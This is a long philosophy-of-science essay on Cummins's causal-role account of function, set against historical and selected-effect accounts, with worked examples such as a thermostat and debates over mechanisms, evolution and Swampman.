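# Causal-role accounts of function and the attribution of goals to systems

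## What it means to ascribe a function

A function ascription is a statement about what a part does, or what it is for, in the whole it belongs to. Philosophers' most common example is "The function of the heart is to pump blood." Biologists routinely make such statements about kidneys, engineers about pistons, and sociologists about religious rituals. Since the 1950s, philosophers of science have argued over what these statements mean and what they explain. The philosopher Robert Cummins proposed one of the main answers, the causal-role account, in 1975. Its chief rivals define a thing's function by its history of natural selection, learning or design.

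Much of the argument depends on an ambiguity in statements about function. "To pump blood" may answer the question of why vertebrates have hearts or the question of how blood gets around the body. A physiologist who wants to know how circulation works needs to know that the heart pumps, but not where hearts came from. Someone who asks why hearts exist wants to know about causes that were at work before any present heart existed. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, makes the same point with myelin, the sheath around some nerve cells, whose function is to let signals travel efficiently over long distances. A scientist who says so may be explaining why the myelin is there or how the brain manages its more complex tasks, and the wording alone does not show which.

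### Functions and goals

A capacity, which philosophers also call a disposition, is what a thing would do under given conditions. Even dry sugar has the capacity to dissolve in water. When a part contributes to a capacity of a larger whole, that whole is the part's containing system. The heart's containing system is the circulatory system, which can carry oxygen, food and waste around the body. The heart is in turn a containing system for its valves and chambers.

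In this vocabulary, parts have functions and whole systems have goals. A system has a goal if it tends to reach or keep a certain state from many starting points and despite disturbances, as a warm-blooded animal keeps its body temperature steady in hot and cold weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) traces one influential version of this idea to a 1943 paper by Norbert Wiener and colleagues, who held that purposeful behavior in animals and machines is behavior controlled by negative feedback. In negative feedback, a departure from some state sets off a change that reduces the departure.

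A part can have a function without having a goal itself and without belonging to a system that has one. One function of a sweat gland is to help keep the body's temperature steady, but the gland by itself does not tend toward any particular temperature. It secretes when nerves stimulate it. Pistons have a function in a car's capacity to carry people, although an ordinary car with nobody at the wheel does not tend toward any destination.

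Ernest Nagel, one of the philosophers who began the modern debate, also distinguished goals from functions. According to a *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, he treated explanations of goal-directed processes and explanations of functions as the two main types of teleological explanation (explanation by ends or purposes). "Fish have gills in order to obtain oxygen" was a typical example of the functional type. But he still counted an effect as a function only relative to a goal state of the larger system, such as an organism's survival, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*. By goals he meant the activities that researchers take to be characteristic of the system, not conscious aims.

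### Deducing the heart from its work

Nagel and Carl Hempel, writing around 1960, thought that to explain a fact is to deduce it from premises that include a general law. They also assumed that a statement of a part's function explains why the part is present. If both assumptions are right, we should be able to start from what the heart does and deduce that the heart is there.

Hempel began with the difference between a function and a mere effect. Hearts pump blood and they also make a thumping noise, yet nobody outside a philosophy seminar thinks that hearts are for thumping. His answer was that circulation, unlike the noise, secures something necessary for the organism to work properly, namely the supply of nutrients and the removal of waste. He then tried to turn this into an explanation of the heart's presence. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, sets out the resulting argument,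 which runs roughly as follows:

1. At time *t*, system *s* functions adequately in a setting of kind *c*.
2. In such a setting, *s* functions adequately only if condition *n* holds.
3. If *s* had trait *i*, condition *n* would hold.
4. Therefore *s* has trait *i* at time *t*.

The conclusion does not follow. Although the premises guarantee that *n* holds, a trait other than *i* might be responsible for it. Changing the third premise to "*n* would hold *only* if *s* had trait *i*" would make the argument valid, but the new premise is usually false, since an artificial pump can also keep blood moving. Hempel saw this and rejected the change, so his explanation remained invalid.

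Nagel accepted the stronger premise. On Nagel's analysis, saying that part *A* has the function of letting a system *S* carry on some process *P* means that any system organized like *S*, in the same surroundings, carries on *P*, and that no such system would do so without *A*. It follows that *S* has *A*. So "the function of chlorophyll in plants is to enable them to perform photosynthesis" means that chlorophyll is necessary for photosynthesis. Nagel replied to the objection that something else might do the job by saying that, as far as anyone knows, chlorophyll is necessary in green plants. Even if that is true of chlorophyll, it is not true of hearts. Cummins considers an amendment under which the part need only be necessary in normal circumstances, but objects that it fails for kidneys. The function of a person's left kidney is to remove waste from the blood, but it is not normally necessary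 for this, because the right one would manage alone. If scientists had at first discovered only the left kidney, anything they said about its function would have been false on this analysis.

Cummins also objects that deducing chlorophyll from photosynthesis, even if the deduction worked, would not explain why the chlorophyll is there. One can likewise deduce a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain why the building is there or why it is that tall. An explanation of why a natural structure is present has to cite what caused it to be present, and neither Hempel's argument nor Nagel's does.

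### Functions from history

In 1973 Larry Wright put a cause back in. His formula is famously short. The function of X is Z, he proposed, if and only if:

- (a) X is there because it does Z, and
- (b) Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Philosophers call this an etiological account, from the Greek word for cause. Clause (a) separates functions from side effects and lucky benefits. Hearts are there because they pump, not because they thump, so pumping is the function and the noise is a side effect. Holding up glasses is a lucky benefit of noses, since it is not why people have them. Clause (b) requires that the effect that explains why the thing is there also result from its being there.

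Godfrey-Smith credits part of Wright's success to a more relaxed idea of explanation. On this view, one can explain why a thing is there by citing something that rules out some alternatives, or makes them less likely, without ruling out all of them. The possibility of an artificial pump is therefore no longer a problem. Wright's formula also covers manufactured things without modification. Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, gives the example of windshield wipers, which are on the car because they remove water and the manufacturer put them there for that reason. Hempel and Nagel had biology and the social sciences in mind, and *What Functions Explain* (2000) points out that Hempel's analysis does not apply to most artifacts.

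Wright's formula is so short that odd things satisfy it. Godfrey-Smith adapts a case from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, in which a small rock in a fast stream holds up a larger rock. Without the larger rock on top, the current would wash the small one away. So the small rock is there because it supports the larger one, and supporting the larger one is a consequence of its being there. By the formula, supporting the larger rock is the small rock's function, which seems wrong.

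Timing is also a problem. A heart has to exist before it can pump, so its own pumping cannot explain why it exists. Selected-effect accounts deal with both difficulties. They explain a heart's existence by the pumping of earlier hearts, since animals whose hearts pumped well left descendants that inherited hearts. The rock in the stream has no function because it has no ancestors whose effects could explain it.

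*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) builds this into a general theory. Roughly, an item has a "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier items that performed that function, and it exists because they performed it. A further condition covers new things produced by a device that has its own proper function, so the theory can include learned behaviors and inventions as well as organs. *Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander, 1991) keeps to biology and defines a trait's proper function as the effect for which natural selection selected it.

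Millikan and Neander disagree about what sort of claim they are making when they define function. Critics had objected that William Harvey knew what the heart was for in the seventeenth century, long before anyone had heard of natural selection, so "function" could hardly *mean* an effect favored by selection. Millikan replies that her definition is like the chemist's statement that water is H₂O, which was true of water before there were chemists, and does not describe what people have in mind when they use the word. Neander thinks conceptual analysis is worth defending here, provided that it analyzes the concept the relevant scientists use.

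The short version of the selected-effect definition is too broad. Fruit flies can carry a gene, the segregation distorter, that sabotages the sperm carrying its rival. In a male with one copy, 95 to 99 percent of the working sperm carry the distorter, so the sabotage helps the gene spread. The gene also leaves males with two copies sterile or dead before they can breed. Biologists do not call this sabotage the gene's function. Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, argues that the fuller definitions by Millikan and Neander avoid the problem because they require the trait to have contributed to the fitness of the organisms that carried it. A selected-effect function is therefore an effect for which selection favored a hereditary trait, and by which that trait helped the ancestors of its present bearers survive and reproduce.

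In *Function without purpose* (1994), Amundson and Lauder prefer the term "selected effect" to the older "etiological", which they find confusing in this setting. "Etiological" is useful for the wider family, which includes functions that come from learning or design. Cummins (1975) used "selected effects" differently, to describe theories like Hempel's and Nagel's, in which the philosopher selects certain effects of a part and calls them its functions.

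### Functions from present workings

Cummins rejected the assumption, shared by all these theories, that we name a part's function to explain why the part is there. On the causal-role account, a part's function is what it now contributes to some capacity of the larger system. The heart's pumping helps explain circulation, but it does not have to explain where hearts came from, which biologists can study through genetics and evolutionary theory.

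The causal-role account avoids the difficulty that Hempel and Nagel could not solve. It does not require us to deduce that a heart is present from the fact that blood circulates, so the possibility of artificial pumps is no objection to it. An artificial pump in a patient's chest has the function of pumping, just as a heart does. The left kidney's function is to remove waste because that is its contribution, regardless of what the right kidney could do without it.

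Philosophers usually expect an account of function to meet three requirements, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as canonical in the debate though not universally accepted. The account should show how functions explain something. It should distinguish functions from lucky effects, such as the nose's usefulness for holding up glasses. It should also allow for malfunction, in which a thing has a function but fails to perform it.

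Selected-effect accounts were largely built to meet all of these. A diseased heart that cannot pump still descends from hearts that did, so pumping is still its function and the heart is failing at it. The causal-role account explains how the whole works, but not why the part is there. Philosophers dispute how well it separates functions from lucky effects, since a lucky effect can also contribute to a capacity.

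Cummins rejects the demand about malfunction. On his view, anything that functions as a pump in a system must be able to pump in that system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a heart that may not circulate enough blood to keep the animal alive because it has a hole in its septum, the wall between its chambers. On the causal-role account, such a heart lacks the function rather than failing to perform it. Many philosophers regard this as a serious problem for the account, and some think Cummins could have avoided it.

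Most of the time the two kinds of account agree, because most parts of organisms still do what selection favored them for doing. The choice between them matters when the origin of a system is unknown. Paleontologists can often work out from a fossil how a limb or a jaw could move, but they generally cannot recover the selection pressures that produced it, which is why Amundson and Lauder argued that paleontology must depend on causal-role functions. Archaeologists sometimes dig up devices with no record of who made them or why. If function depends on history, they have to guess at the function of such a device even if they understand how it works. Millikan accepts an extreme form of this result. If a chance collision of molecules produced an exact double of a living person, the thing in its chest that looked and behaved like a heart would not have circulating blood as a proper function. On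 the causal-role account, it would have every function that the original heart has.

A thing's origin can also be a poor guide to its function. Cummins imagines a visitor who points to the upright part of a sundial and asks why it is there. "Because it casts a shadow that tells the time" is a good answer if somebody put it there for that reason. But suppose the sundial formed by accident when an ancient building collapsed and a block of stone stuck in a mosaic of the zodiac, and local people have told the time by it for centuries. The answer is then false as an account of how the stone got there, though it still correctly describes what the stone does for the people who use it. Cummins also mentions things that were designed but may have come to do something other than what their designers intended, such as social institutions and complex computers.

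## Cummins's definition of function

Cummins holds that anything that functions as a pump must be able to pump, so ascribing a function to a part is partly ascribing a capacity to it. Cummins sets aside a looser use of the word, in which a safety device's function can be to prevent accidents even if it cannot prevent any. That use depends on what a designer or user intended, and the things scientists most want to analyze, such as brains and societies, mostly have no designers.

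Parts can do many things that are not their functions, so calling a capacity a function must mean more than that the part has it. Cummins bases this further condition on how scientists explain capacities.

### Two ways to explain a capacity

Sugar dissolves in water and most things do not, so something about sugar must account for the difference. Explaining a capacity means showing how the conditions that trigger it bring about the result. Cummins describes two strategies for doing this.

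The subsumption strategy explains the behavior as an instance of a general law. Cummins illustrates it with "elevancy", the philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy's name for the tendency of some objects to rise in water of their own accord. By Archimedes' principle, water pushes a submerged object upward with a force equal to the weight of the water it displaces. A one-liter block of wood with a mass of 0.6 kg weighs about 5.9 newtons and displaces water weighing about 9.8 newtons, so when it is released underwater, a net force of about 3.9 newtons pushes it toward the surface. The same laws explain why a stone sinks, since it weighs more than the water it displaces. The explanation requires the block's mass and volume, but not its internal structure.

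The analytical strategy breaks a capacity down into simpler capacities, which may belong to the thing itself or to its parts. It then shows that exercising the simpler capacities in a "programmed" way amounts to exercising the original one. By "programmed" Cummins only means organized in a way that one could write down as a program or flow chart, whether or not there is a computer or a programmer.

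Cummins's plainest example is an assembly line, which can produce a car even if nobody working on it could build one. Each worker or machine has one task, and the line produces a car when they all do their tasks in the right order. A worker may also be able to juggle, but the worker's function on the line is whatever we would mention in explaining how the line makes cars. If the line also makes vans, a skill that contributes nothing to the cars may be the worker's function with respect to the vans.

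Circuit diagrams work the same way. Each symbol stands for any physical object with a certain capacity, such as resisting a current or storing charge, and the lines show how the objects connect. An engineer can use the diagram to explain how a radio picks up a station without knowing what the resistors are made of.

Physiologists can combine the two strategies. They analyze an organism's capacities into those of its circulatory, digestive and other systems, and then into those of organs and tissues, ideally until the capacities are simple enough to bring under general laws. The analysis also determines what belongs to a system. Cummins wrote in 1975 that glial cells were unquestionably part of the brain, but that there was some question whether they were part of the nervous system or merely auxiliary to it. The answer depends on whether their capacities help to explain how an animal responds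 to stimuli and coordinates its movements.

### The definition clause by clause

In Cummins's definition, φ and ψ stand for things that a part or a system can do. Lightly reworded, it runs as follows. A part *x* of a system *s* has the function of φ-ing, relative to an analysis *A* of how *s* is able to ψ, if and only if:

- (a) *x* can φ in *s*, and
- (b) *A* appropriately and adequately explains how *s* is able to ψ, partly by citing *x*'s capacity to φ in *s*.

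Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, illustrates the definition with the usual example. The part *x* is the heart and the system *s* is the circulatory system. To ψ is to deliver oxygen and nutrients to the body's tissues, and to φ is to pump blood. *A* is the physiologist's account of how hearts, arteries, valves and kidneys together make the delivery possible.

Clause (a) concerns what the part can do, so the part need not be doing it now. A fire sprinkler that has never been exposed to a fire can have the function of putting fires out. The words "in *s*" require that the part be able to do it within the system. A heart in a jar might pump again if a surgeon connected it to someone, but while it is in the jar it has no function in anyone's circulation. Neither clause refers to how the part came to be where it is.

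Clause (b) makes the function depend on a successful explanation. The analysis is adequate only if the capacities it cites really produce the system's capacity when the parts exercise them in the way described. "Partly by citing" means that the part's contribution must help explain the system's capacity. The heart's reddish color does not help explain how blood circulates, since we can leave it out and still have an explanation. "Appropriately" is harder to define precisely. Cummins uses it to exclude cases in which the analytical strategy is hardly worth using, and he offers three rough measures of when the strategy is worthwhile.

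He also needs a variant for capacities that break down into other capacities of the whole system. Someone who knows nothing about cooking can bake a cake by following a recipe whose steps require no special skill. Stirring has a function, perhaps to keep the mixture from sticking to the pot, though nobody would say that stirring is a function of the cook. In the variant, an activity of the whole system takes the place of the part *x*. Stirring may have a different function in another recipe, or later in the same one.

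### What relativity to an analysis implies

On this definition, "the function of the heart is to pump" is incomplete, just as "Leeds is to the north" is. It sounds complete because people usually assume that the relevant capacity is the circulation of blood. Relative to a different capacity, the heart may have a different function, even making a noise.

Two people can therefore ascribe different functions to the same part without disagreeing. We choose which capacity to explain, but whether the part contributes to that capacity is a matter of fact. A physiologist who said that the spleen pumps blood around the body would be wrong, whatever their interests.

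Cummins defines function relative to a capacity, which also lets him avoid a regress that he finds in earlier theories. The contractile vacuole, for example, is a small sac that freshwater protozoans (single-celled organisms) use to expel excess water. If a part's function had to be its contribution to some function of the whole, we couldn't say what the vacuole is for until we knew what the protozoan is for. The protozoan may not be for anything, and if it is, we need a still larger system with a function of its own, and so on. Cummins's definition requires only that the protozoan be able to do something. It can live in fresh water without bursting, and the vacuole helps explain how.

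It follows that a system contained in nothing larger has no function, although its parts may have many. If nothing contains the universe, for example, the universe has no function. An organism has a function only when we treat it as part of a larger system and explain what that system can do. Cummins mentions hives, corporations and ecosystems as examples of such systems. A bee may have the function of gathering nectar in the hive, but it has no function when considered by itself.

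### A thermostat worked through

A simple heating system shows how the definition applies. It keeps a room between 19 and 21°C and has three parts: a strip of two bonded metals, an electrical contact and a 2 kW heater. The metals expand by different amounts as they warm, which bends the strip. At 21°C the strip pushes the contact open and the heater turns off. The contact has a snap action, so it does not close again until the strip has straightened to its position at 19°C. It is 0°C outside, and the room loses heat at 1 kW.

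While the heater is on, the room gains 2 kW and loses 1 kW, so it warms at a net 1 kW. While the heater is off, the room loses 1 kW. Suppose warming the room and its contents by one degree takes 0.25 kWh. Warming them from 19 to 21°C then takes 0.5 kWh, or half an hour at a net 1 kW. Cooling back to 19°C takes another half hour, so the heater runs half the time.

The general result does not depend on how much heat the room stores. Let *P* be the heater's power, *L* the rate of heat loss, and *C* the energy needed to warm the room by one degree. Then:

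- time on = 2*C* / (*P* − *L*)
- time off = 2*C* / *L*
- share of time on = time on / (time on + time off) = *L* / *P* = 1 kW / 2 kW = 50%

A room that stores more heat goes through longer cycles, but *C* cancels out of the share. (The loss is really about 0.95 kW at 19°C and 1.05 kW at 21°C, but in this case the differences cancel too.) If the loss rises above 2 kW, the room gets too cold even though the heater stays on. Like any capacity, the system's capacity to keep the room between 19 and 21°C holds only under certain conditions.

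We can now state the functions of the parts, relative to this analysis of how the system keeps the room within its range:

- The strip's function is to open the contact when the room reaches 21°C and let it close when the room falls to 19°C.
- The contact's function is to switch the heater's current on and off.
- The heater's function is to supply heat faster than the room loses it.

Each part can do what is listed for it, and the explanation would be incomplete without any one of them. Someone who counted the room as part of the system could add that the walls have the function of keeping heat loss below 2 kW. If we were explaining how wet laundry dries in the same room, we might mention the heater again, but its function would then be to help evaporate water. The heating system as a whole has no function until we treat it as part of something larger, such as a nursery that raises seedlings,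 and whether it has a goal is a separate question.

### How interesting an analysis is

One can analyze almost anything into parts that do something. Cummins therefore proposes that the explanatory interest of an analysis is roughly proportional to three things:

1. how much less sophisticated the simpler capacities are than the capacity they explain;
2. how different in type they are from it;
3. how complex the organization is that gets from the simpler capacities to the capacity they explain.

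The measures tend to rise together, because a wider gap between what the parts can do and what the system can do takes more organization to bridge. Cummins's favorite case is the computer, in which parts that can only store ones and zeros make up a machine that can solve logic problems. When organization explains so much, the physical material matters less. This is why, he suggests, a person and a machine might solve a problem in substantially the same way. A bell and a synthesizer can also make similar sounds, but we would not expect the same explanation for both, because the bell has no elaborate organization to describe.

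The thermostat shows a reasonably large gap in sophistication between the whole system and its parts, since none of the parts can hold a room at a steady temperature. If the heater were left on by itself, it would warm the room until heat loss reached 2 kW, at about 40°C in freezing weather. The parts' capacities differ in type from the system's to varying degrees. Bending and conducting electricity are quite unlike keeping a room at 20°C, but giving off heat is rather closer to it.

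The strip moves the contact, the contact controls the heater, and the heater warms the air around the strip. This organization is simple, but the system's behavior depends on it. If an electrician wired the contact the wrong way around, the heater would come on above 21°C and go off below 19°C. The parts could still do everything they could do before, but the room would heat up toward 40°C or cool toward freezing, depending on how it started.

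A 1 kW heater that runs all the time would also keep the room at about 20°C in the same weather, because the heat it supplied would equal the heat lost. This follows from a general law, and a functional analysis would add very little. If the temperature outside fell to −10°C, this room would cool to about 10°C, while the room with the thermostat would stay in its range, with the heater running about 75 percent of the time. Explaining why that room stays in its range requires an account of how the parts work together.

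Cummins does not say how much interest is enough. He concedes that good and pointless uses of the strategy differ in degree, and that philosophers may find this disappointing. Craver objects that the measures are only symptoms of a good analysis. Cummins never explains what makes one capacity "less sophisticated" than another or "different in type" from it, and he says little about what organization is.

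### Organization and mechanisms

Craver's remedy is to restrict the systems in the definition to mechanisms. A mechanism is a collection of things and activities organized to produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. To define organization, Craver borrows four tests from the philosopher William Wimsatt for a whole that is merely the sum of its parts. We can rearrange or swap the parts of such a whole without affecting the property that interests us. Adding or removing parts changes only the amount of the property. We can take the whole apart and put it back together. Finally, no part helps or hinders another in ways that affect the property.

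The volume of gin in a glass passes all these tests. Stirring the gin does not change its volume, and pouring some off leaves less gin but does not otherwise affect the rest. The circulatory system fails them. Hearts and kidneys cannot change places, because kidneys cannot pump blood and hearts cannot filter it. The order of events also matters, since blood has to pick up oxygen in the lungs before it can deliver any.

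A part's role also depends on its location. The heart has to sit between the right vessels, and the thermostat's strip has to be in the room it helps to regulate. If the strip were outside in freezing air, it would never open the contact, and the heater would run continuously. Craver's version of the definition therefore requires us to say both what a part can do and how it fits in with the others in space, in time and in what they do to one another.

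This makes "organization" much clearer, but it also narrows the account. The cook following a recipe carries out an organized series of activities that we can describe without mentioning the cook's parts. Cummins wanted his analytical strategy to cover such cases.

### Whether an analysis needs a mechanism

An analysis may show how a system *could* do something without showing how it does it. In a 1983 book on psychological explanation, Cummins required a complete explanation to include two steps. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers must first analyze the capacity and then show that the system contains a physical structure that realizes the analysis.

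Multiplication shows why the second step is necessary. Cummins (2000), in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, imagines two machines that multiply. One works digit by digit, as children learn to do at school, and the other uses repeated addition. Given 27 and 32, both produce 864, so their answers do not show which analysis is true of which machine. Their timing may show this, because the adding machine takes about twice as long to multiply a number by 24 as by 12, whereas the school method takes about the same time for both, since each has two digits. But timing is not conclusive either, because an engineer could build a machine that used the school method and delayed its answers to match the adding machine's timing.

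A person multiplying 27 by 32 on paper adds 54 and 810. One step is adding the 5 and the 1 in the tens column. The person can do this, but Cummins says that, as far as anyone knows, no part of the person's brain has the job of adding 5 and 1. He therefore distinguishes the analysis of a capacity from the analysis of a system into components. But the analysis of a capacity has to end in capacities that the analysis into components can explain. Otherwise we have no reason to think it shows how this particular system multiplies.

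Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver went further in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011). They argued that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism that omits some of its structure, and that filling in the gaps turns it into a full mechanistic explanation. For example, a thermostat's flow chart might read "below 19, heat; above 21, stop". The chart fits a device with a metal strip and a contact as well as one with a digital sensor and a chip, and on their view it is an unfinished description of either. In a blog post about a draft of the paper, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini concluded that psychology describes aspects of the same mechanisms that neuroscientists study and does not offer a separate kind of explanation.

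Craver had already argued that a diagram whose boxes do not correspond to real components either redescribes what the system does or shows one way it might do it. Weiskopf (2020), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, replies that psychologists can test an analysis without knowing the components. Cummins himself required independent evidence for the simpler capacities. If we explain a child's long division by the child's ability to multiply, subtract and copy numbers, we can check whether the child can do those things without examining the child's brain.

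Weiskopf also argues that adding detail would not turn some good psychological models into descriptions of mechanisms. One example is John Hummel and Irving Biederman's 1992 model of how people recognize objects. Its seven layers build up from the edges in a line drawing to combinations of simple solid shapes. Like people, the model recognizes objects well when they change size or appear in mirror image, and less well when the picture is rotated. But its layers may not match separate areas of the brain, and it relies on links that carry signals at infinite speed, which Hummel and Biederman knew to be false. If Weiskopf is right, neuroscientists who learned more about the brain would have to replace some elements of the model rather than fill them in, even though the model already explains something about recognition.

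This point is a stronger objection to the demand that every box match a component than to the 1983 requirement. An analysis can be true of a brain even if the capacity it analyzes depends on activity spread across many parts of that brain. But something in the brain has to produce the capacity, and the infinitely fast links cannot help produce it.

Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, defends Piccinini and Craver for a limited range of explanations. A full explanation of one person's behavior on one occasion should include everything the behavior depended on, including the person's parts. An explanation of why one thing happened rather than another may need much less. In a 1969 memory experiment by the psychologist Saul Sternberg, people saw a list of numbers and then had to say whether a test number had been on it. They took as long to answer when it had been on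 the list as when it had not. Sternberg concluded that they checked the whole list before answering, since people who stopped at a match would have been quicker on average when there was one. This explains why the times were equal without referring to neurons.

Rumana thinks the remaining disagreement depends on what a task is. If a task is just whatever a mechanism does, it is hard to see what a functional analysis adds to a description of the mechanism. But perhaps the situation determines which responses are right, just as 864 is the right answer to 27 times 32 no matter who or what is multiplying. In that case, a functional analysis also includes the task, and is a different kind of explanation from a description of the mechanism.

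We can define a part's function without answering that question, because clause (a) already requires a part with the relevant capacity. If a flow chart for a thermostat has a box marked "sense the temperature", we cannot assign that function to a part until we find the one that does the sensing. Similarly, we can use an analysis of multiplication to explain the function of adding 5 and 1 without assigning a function to any part of the brain.

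## Arguments for leaving history out

Neither clause of Cummins's definition refers to a part's past, so the account is ahistorical. If two systems are alike in their present organization and surroundings, their parts have the same functions, even if the systems came about in different ways.

This claim is about what a function is, so history can still be used as evidence of a thing's function. If an old catalog lists an odd piece of metal as a latch, someone restoring the machine has good reason to look for a door that it might hold shut. On the causal-role account, however, the piece has the function of a latch only if it can hold something shut. The account also allows us to study how functions evolve. Amundson and Lauder point out that anatomists trace changes in causal roles from species to species, much as they trace changes in the shapes of bones.

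On historical accounts, the past is part of what a function is. *Functions and Populations* compares having a selected-effect function to being a sibling or an igneous rock. A rock is igneous only if it formed from molten material, whatever it resembles. On this view, a trait's history determines whether it has a function, while its present dispositions determine whether it can perform that function. Its present workings can still be excellent evidence of its function. Millikan compares them to litmus paper turning red, which indicates acidity but is not what acidity is. The two sides can therefore use the same evidence but disagree about what it is evidence of.

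Ahistorical accounts can be hard to identify. In 1987 the philosophers John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter defined a trait's function as a disposition to help an organism survive and reproduce in its natural habitat. They added that after a sudden change in surroundings, the old habitat would still count as the natural one for a while. Garson, in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function*, applies this to polar bears. If the Arctic ice melted quickly, the function of a bear's thick fur would depend on ice that was no longer there, and therefore on the past. Cummins's definition does not refer to a natural habitat, so it does not depend on the past in this way.

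### What a part does and why it is there

Cummins's own argument starts from explanation. It runs roughly as follows:

1. To explain why a natural structure is present, we have to cite something that caused it to be present.
2. A part can do its work only once it exists, so its doing that work did not cause it to be present.
3. Therefore a part's function does not explain why the part is there.
4. If functions do not explain why parts are there, a definition of function need not mention where the parts came from.

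Redundant parts had already caused problems for attempts to deduce a part's presence from its function, as the left kidney did for Nagel. Cummins adds that the two hemispheres of the brain duplicate some of each other's mechanisms. A person may need a particular duplicate only in abnormal circumstances, and those may differ from person to person because no two nervous systems develop in quite the same way. Neuroscientists can still say with confidence what some of these mechanisms do.

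The obvious objection to the second premise is that hearts exist partly because of what they do, since natural selection favors animals whose hearts help them survive. Cummins replies with the example of the contractile vacuole, which expels excess water from freshwater protozoans. Some marine protozoans also have one, although salt water tends to draw water out of them. The vacuole's function therefore differs between the two groups, but the explanation of its presence is almost certainly the same, namely that the organism inherited genes that specify it. Those genes changed by mutation, which occurs regardless of whether the results will be useful. Cummins says that selection can remove bad genetic plans but cannot alter a plan.

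The vacuole is a weaker example than Cummins thought. A defender of selected effects could say that the marine species inherited the vacuole from ancestors in which it was useful, and that this earlier usefulness explains its presence in both groups. Cummins's point about genetic plans is more general, and McClamrock (1993) responds to it in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*. McClamrock agrees that no heart helped to cause its own existence, but argues that earlier hearts helped to cause later ones. If a mutation produces a more efficient heart, the animal has more endurance when it chases prey or runs from predators. What the new heart does had no influence on whether the mutation occurred, but it affects how many descendants inherit the mutation, so it helps explain why hearts of that type exist some generations later.

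This answers the second premise for types of heart, but philosophers disagree about whether it also explains why a particular animal has one. *Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology* agrees with Cummins that selection changes how common a trait is in a population but does not produce the trait in any individual. The philosopher Elliott Sober compared selection to an entrance test. If a school admits only children who can read, the test explains why everyone in the classroom can read, but not why Sam can. Neander replied that selection is cumulative. When it makes one useful variant common, the next useful mutation is more likely to occur in an animal that already has the first. Selection can therefore help produce complex organs that would otherwise hardly ever arise, whereas an entrance test does not help produce the ability to read.

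Cummins returned to the subject in 2002 with *Neo-teleology*, which attacks the doctrine that we have hearts because of what hearts are for, and that natural selection makes this true because traits spread through populations on account of their functions. Cummins's main objection is that selection requires competing variants, and these usually have the same function. Suppose one type of heart pumps five liters a minute, another pumps five and a half, and animals with the second type leave more offspring. The second type spreads because of the extra half liter. Both types pump blood, so pumping blood cannot explain why one replaced the other. McClamrock's efficient heart is open to the same objection, since the hearts it displaced were also pumps. Cummins and the philosopher Martin Roth later defended this view in a chapter titled *Traits Have Not Evolved to Function the Way They Do Because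 of a Past Advantage*.

The best reply is to weaken the doctrine to the claim that a function explains why a trait persists. Animals are sometimes born with hearts that barely pump, and few of them leave descendants. Pumping therefore helps explain why hearts remain common, even if it does not explain why one design of heart replaced another. I think this is enough to defend the weaker doctrine. Pumping would explain why hearts spread in the first place only if their early rivals did not pump at all.

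The fourth premise is a separate step. Whether biologists use the word "function" for effects that selection favored in the past is a question about biology, and they might do so even if functions explained nothing about why parts are there.

### Harvey and the fossils

Harvey published his discovery about the heart in 1628, more than two centuries before Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, so he could not have known the heart's function if that meant knowing what selection had favored. Nagel, Wright and Boorse all used this objection against historical definitions of function.

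The weak point is the assumption that people must know what something consists in to recognize it. Besides water, Millikan mentions consumption. Doctors diagnosed it long before anyone knew about bacteria, and it turned out to be several respiratory diseases, mainly tuberculosis.

Amundson and Lauder accept this reply, along with Neander's appeal to the concepts of the relevant scientists, and then hold Millikan and Neander to the same standard. If current science decides the matter, functional anatomy counts too, and anatomists ascribe functions without mentioning selection. An anatomist might explain how a fish's jaw crushes snails by saying that a certain muscle contracts and pulls two bones together. The fish's diet may be why the anatomist studies the jaw, but it plays no part in the analysis. If the fish turned out to use its jaw to make mating sounds as well, the anatomist might study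 the muscle under new conditions but would not revise the account of what it does in crushing.

Fossils are a harder test because nobody can watch the animal. In 1964 the paleontologist Martin Rudwick described a method for inferring function from structure. The researcher works out what structure would best perform a proposed function, given the materials available to the animal, and then checks how closely the fossil resembles it. The researcher must assume that the animal was reasonably well built, which may be due to selection, but infers what the structure could do.

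Amundson and Lauder also argue that biologists can seldom establish selected-effect functions, even for living species. Insect wings are among the better cases, because researchers can test models of them. In 1985 Joel Kingsolver and Mimi Koehl found that very short wings gave model insects no aerodynamic advantage but did help them warm up, which lets muscles work faster. Early wings may therefore have spread because they regulated temperature, and selection for flight may have begun only once wings reached a certain size. In that case, the function of insect wings would be to regulate temperature, if a trait's function is whatever selection first favored it for. If the function changed later, biologists would need to know when, and they have almost no hope of finding out.

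It can also be hard to tell which trait selection favored. If insects that stay in the air longer mate more often, and average flight time rises over the generations, wing area will probably rise too. But so may muscle mass, enzyme concentrations, body length and perhaps even leg length, which has no obvious connection with flying. A biologist would then know the selected effect, longer flight, but not which trait to assign it to.

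These are problems of evidence, as Amundson and Lauder acknowledge, and a property can be real even if it is hard to detect. Their case shows that anatomists need a notion of function they can apply without knowing about past selection, but not that nobody needs the historical notion.

### Accidental duplicates

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stood nearby. The lightning destroys Davidson and, by an extraordinary coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica, which walks out of the swamp and goes home to write philosophy. Davidson's interest was in whether Swampman, as he called the replica, would have thoughts. Philosophers of biology ask about his heart:

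1. Swampman's heart circulates his blood exactly as Davidson's did.
2. If it does that, circulating blood is its function.
3. Swampman's heart has no history of selection, learning or design.
4. Therefore a part can have a function without such a history.

The first and third premises are true by stipulation, so the argument depends on the second. Other versions of the story involve larger accidents. Boorse imagined lions that suddenly come into existence. Bigelow and Pargetter imagined a world much like ours that began by chance five minutes ago, and thought it obvious that such a world would still contain functions.

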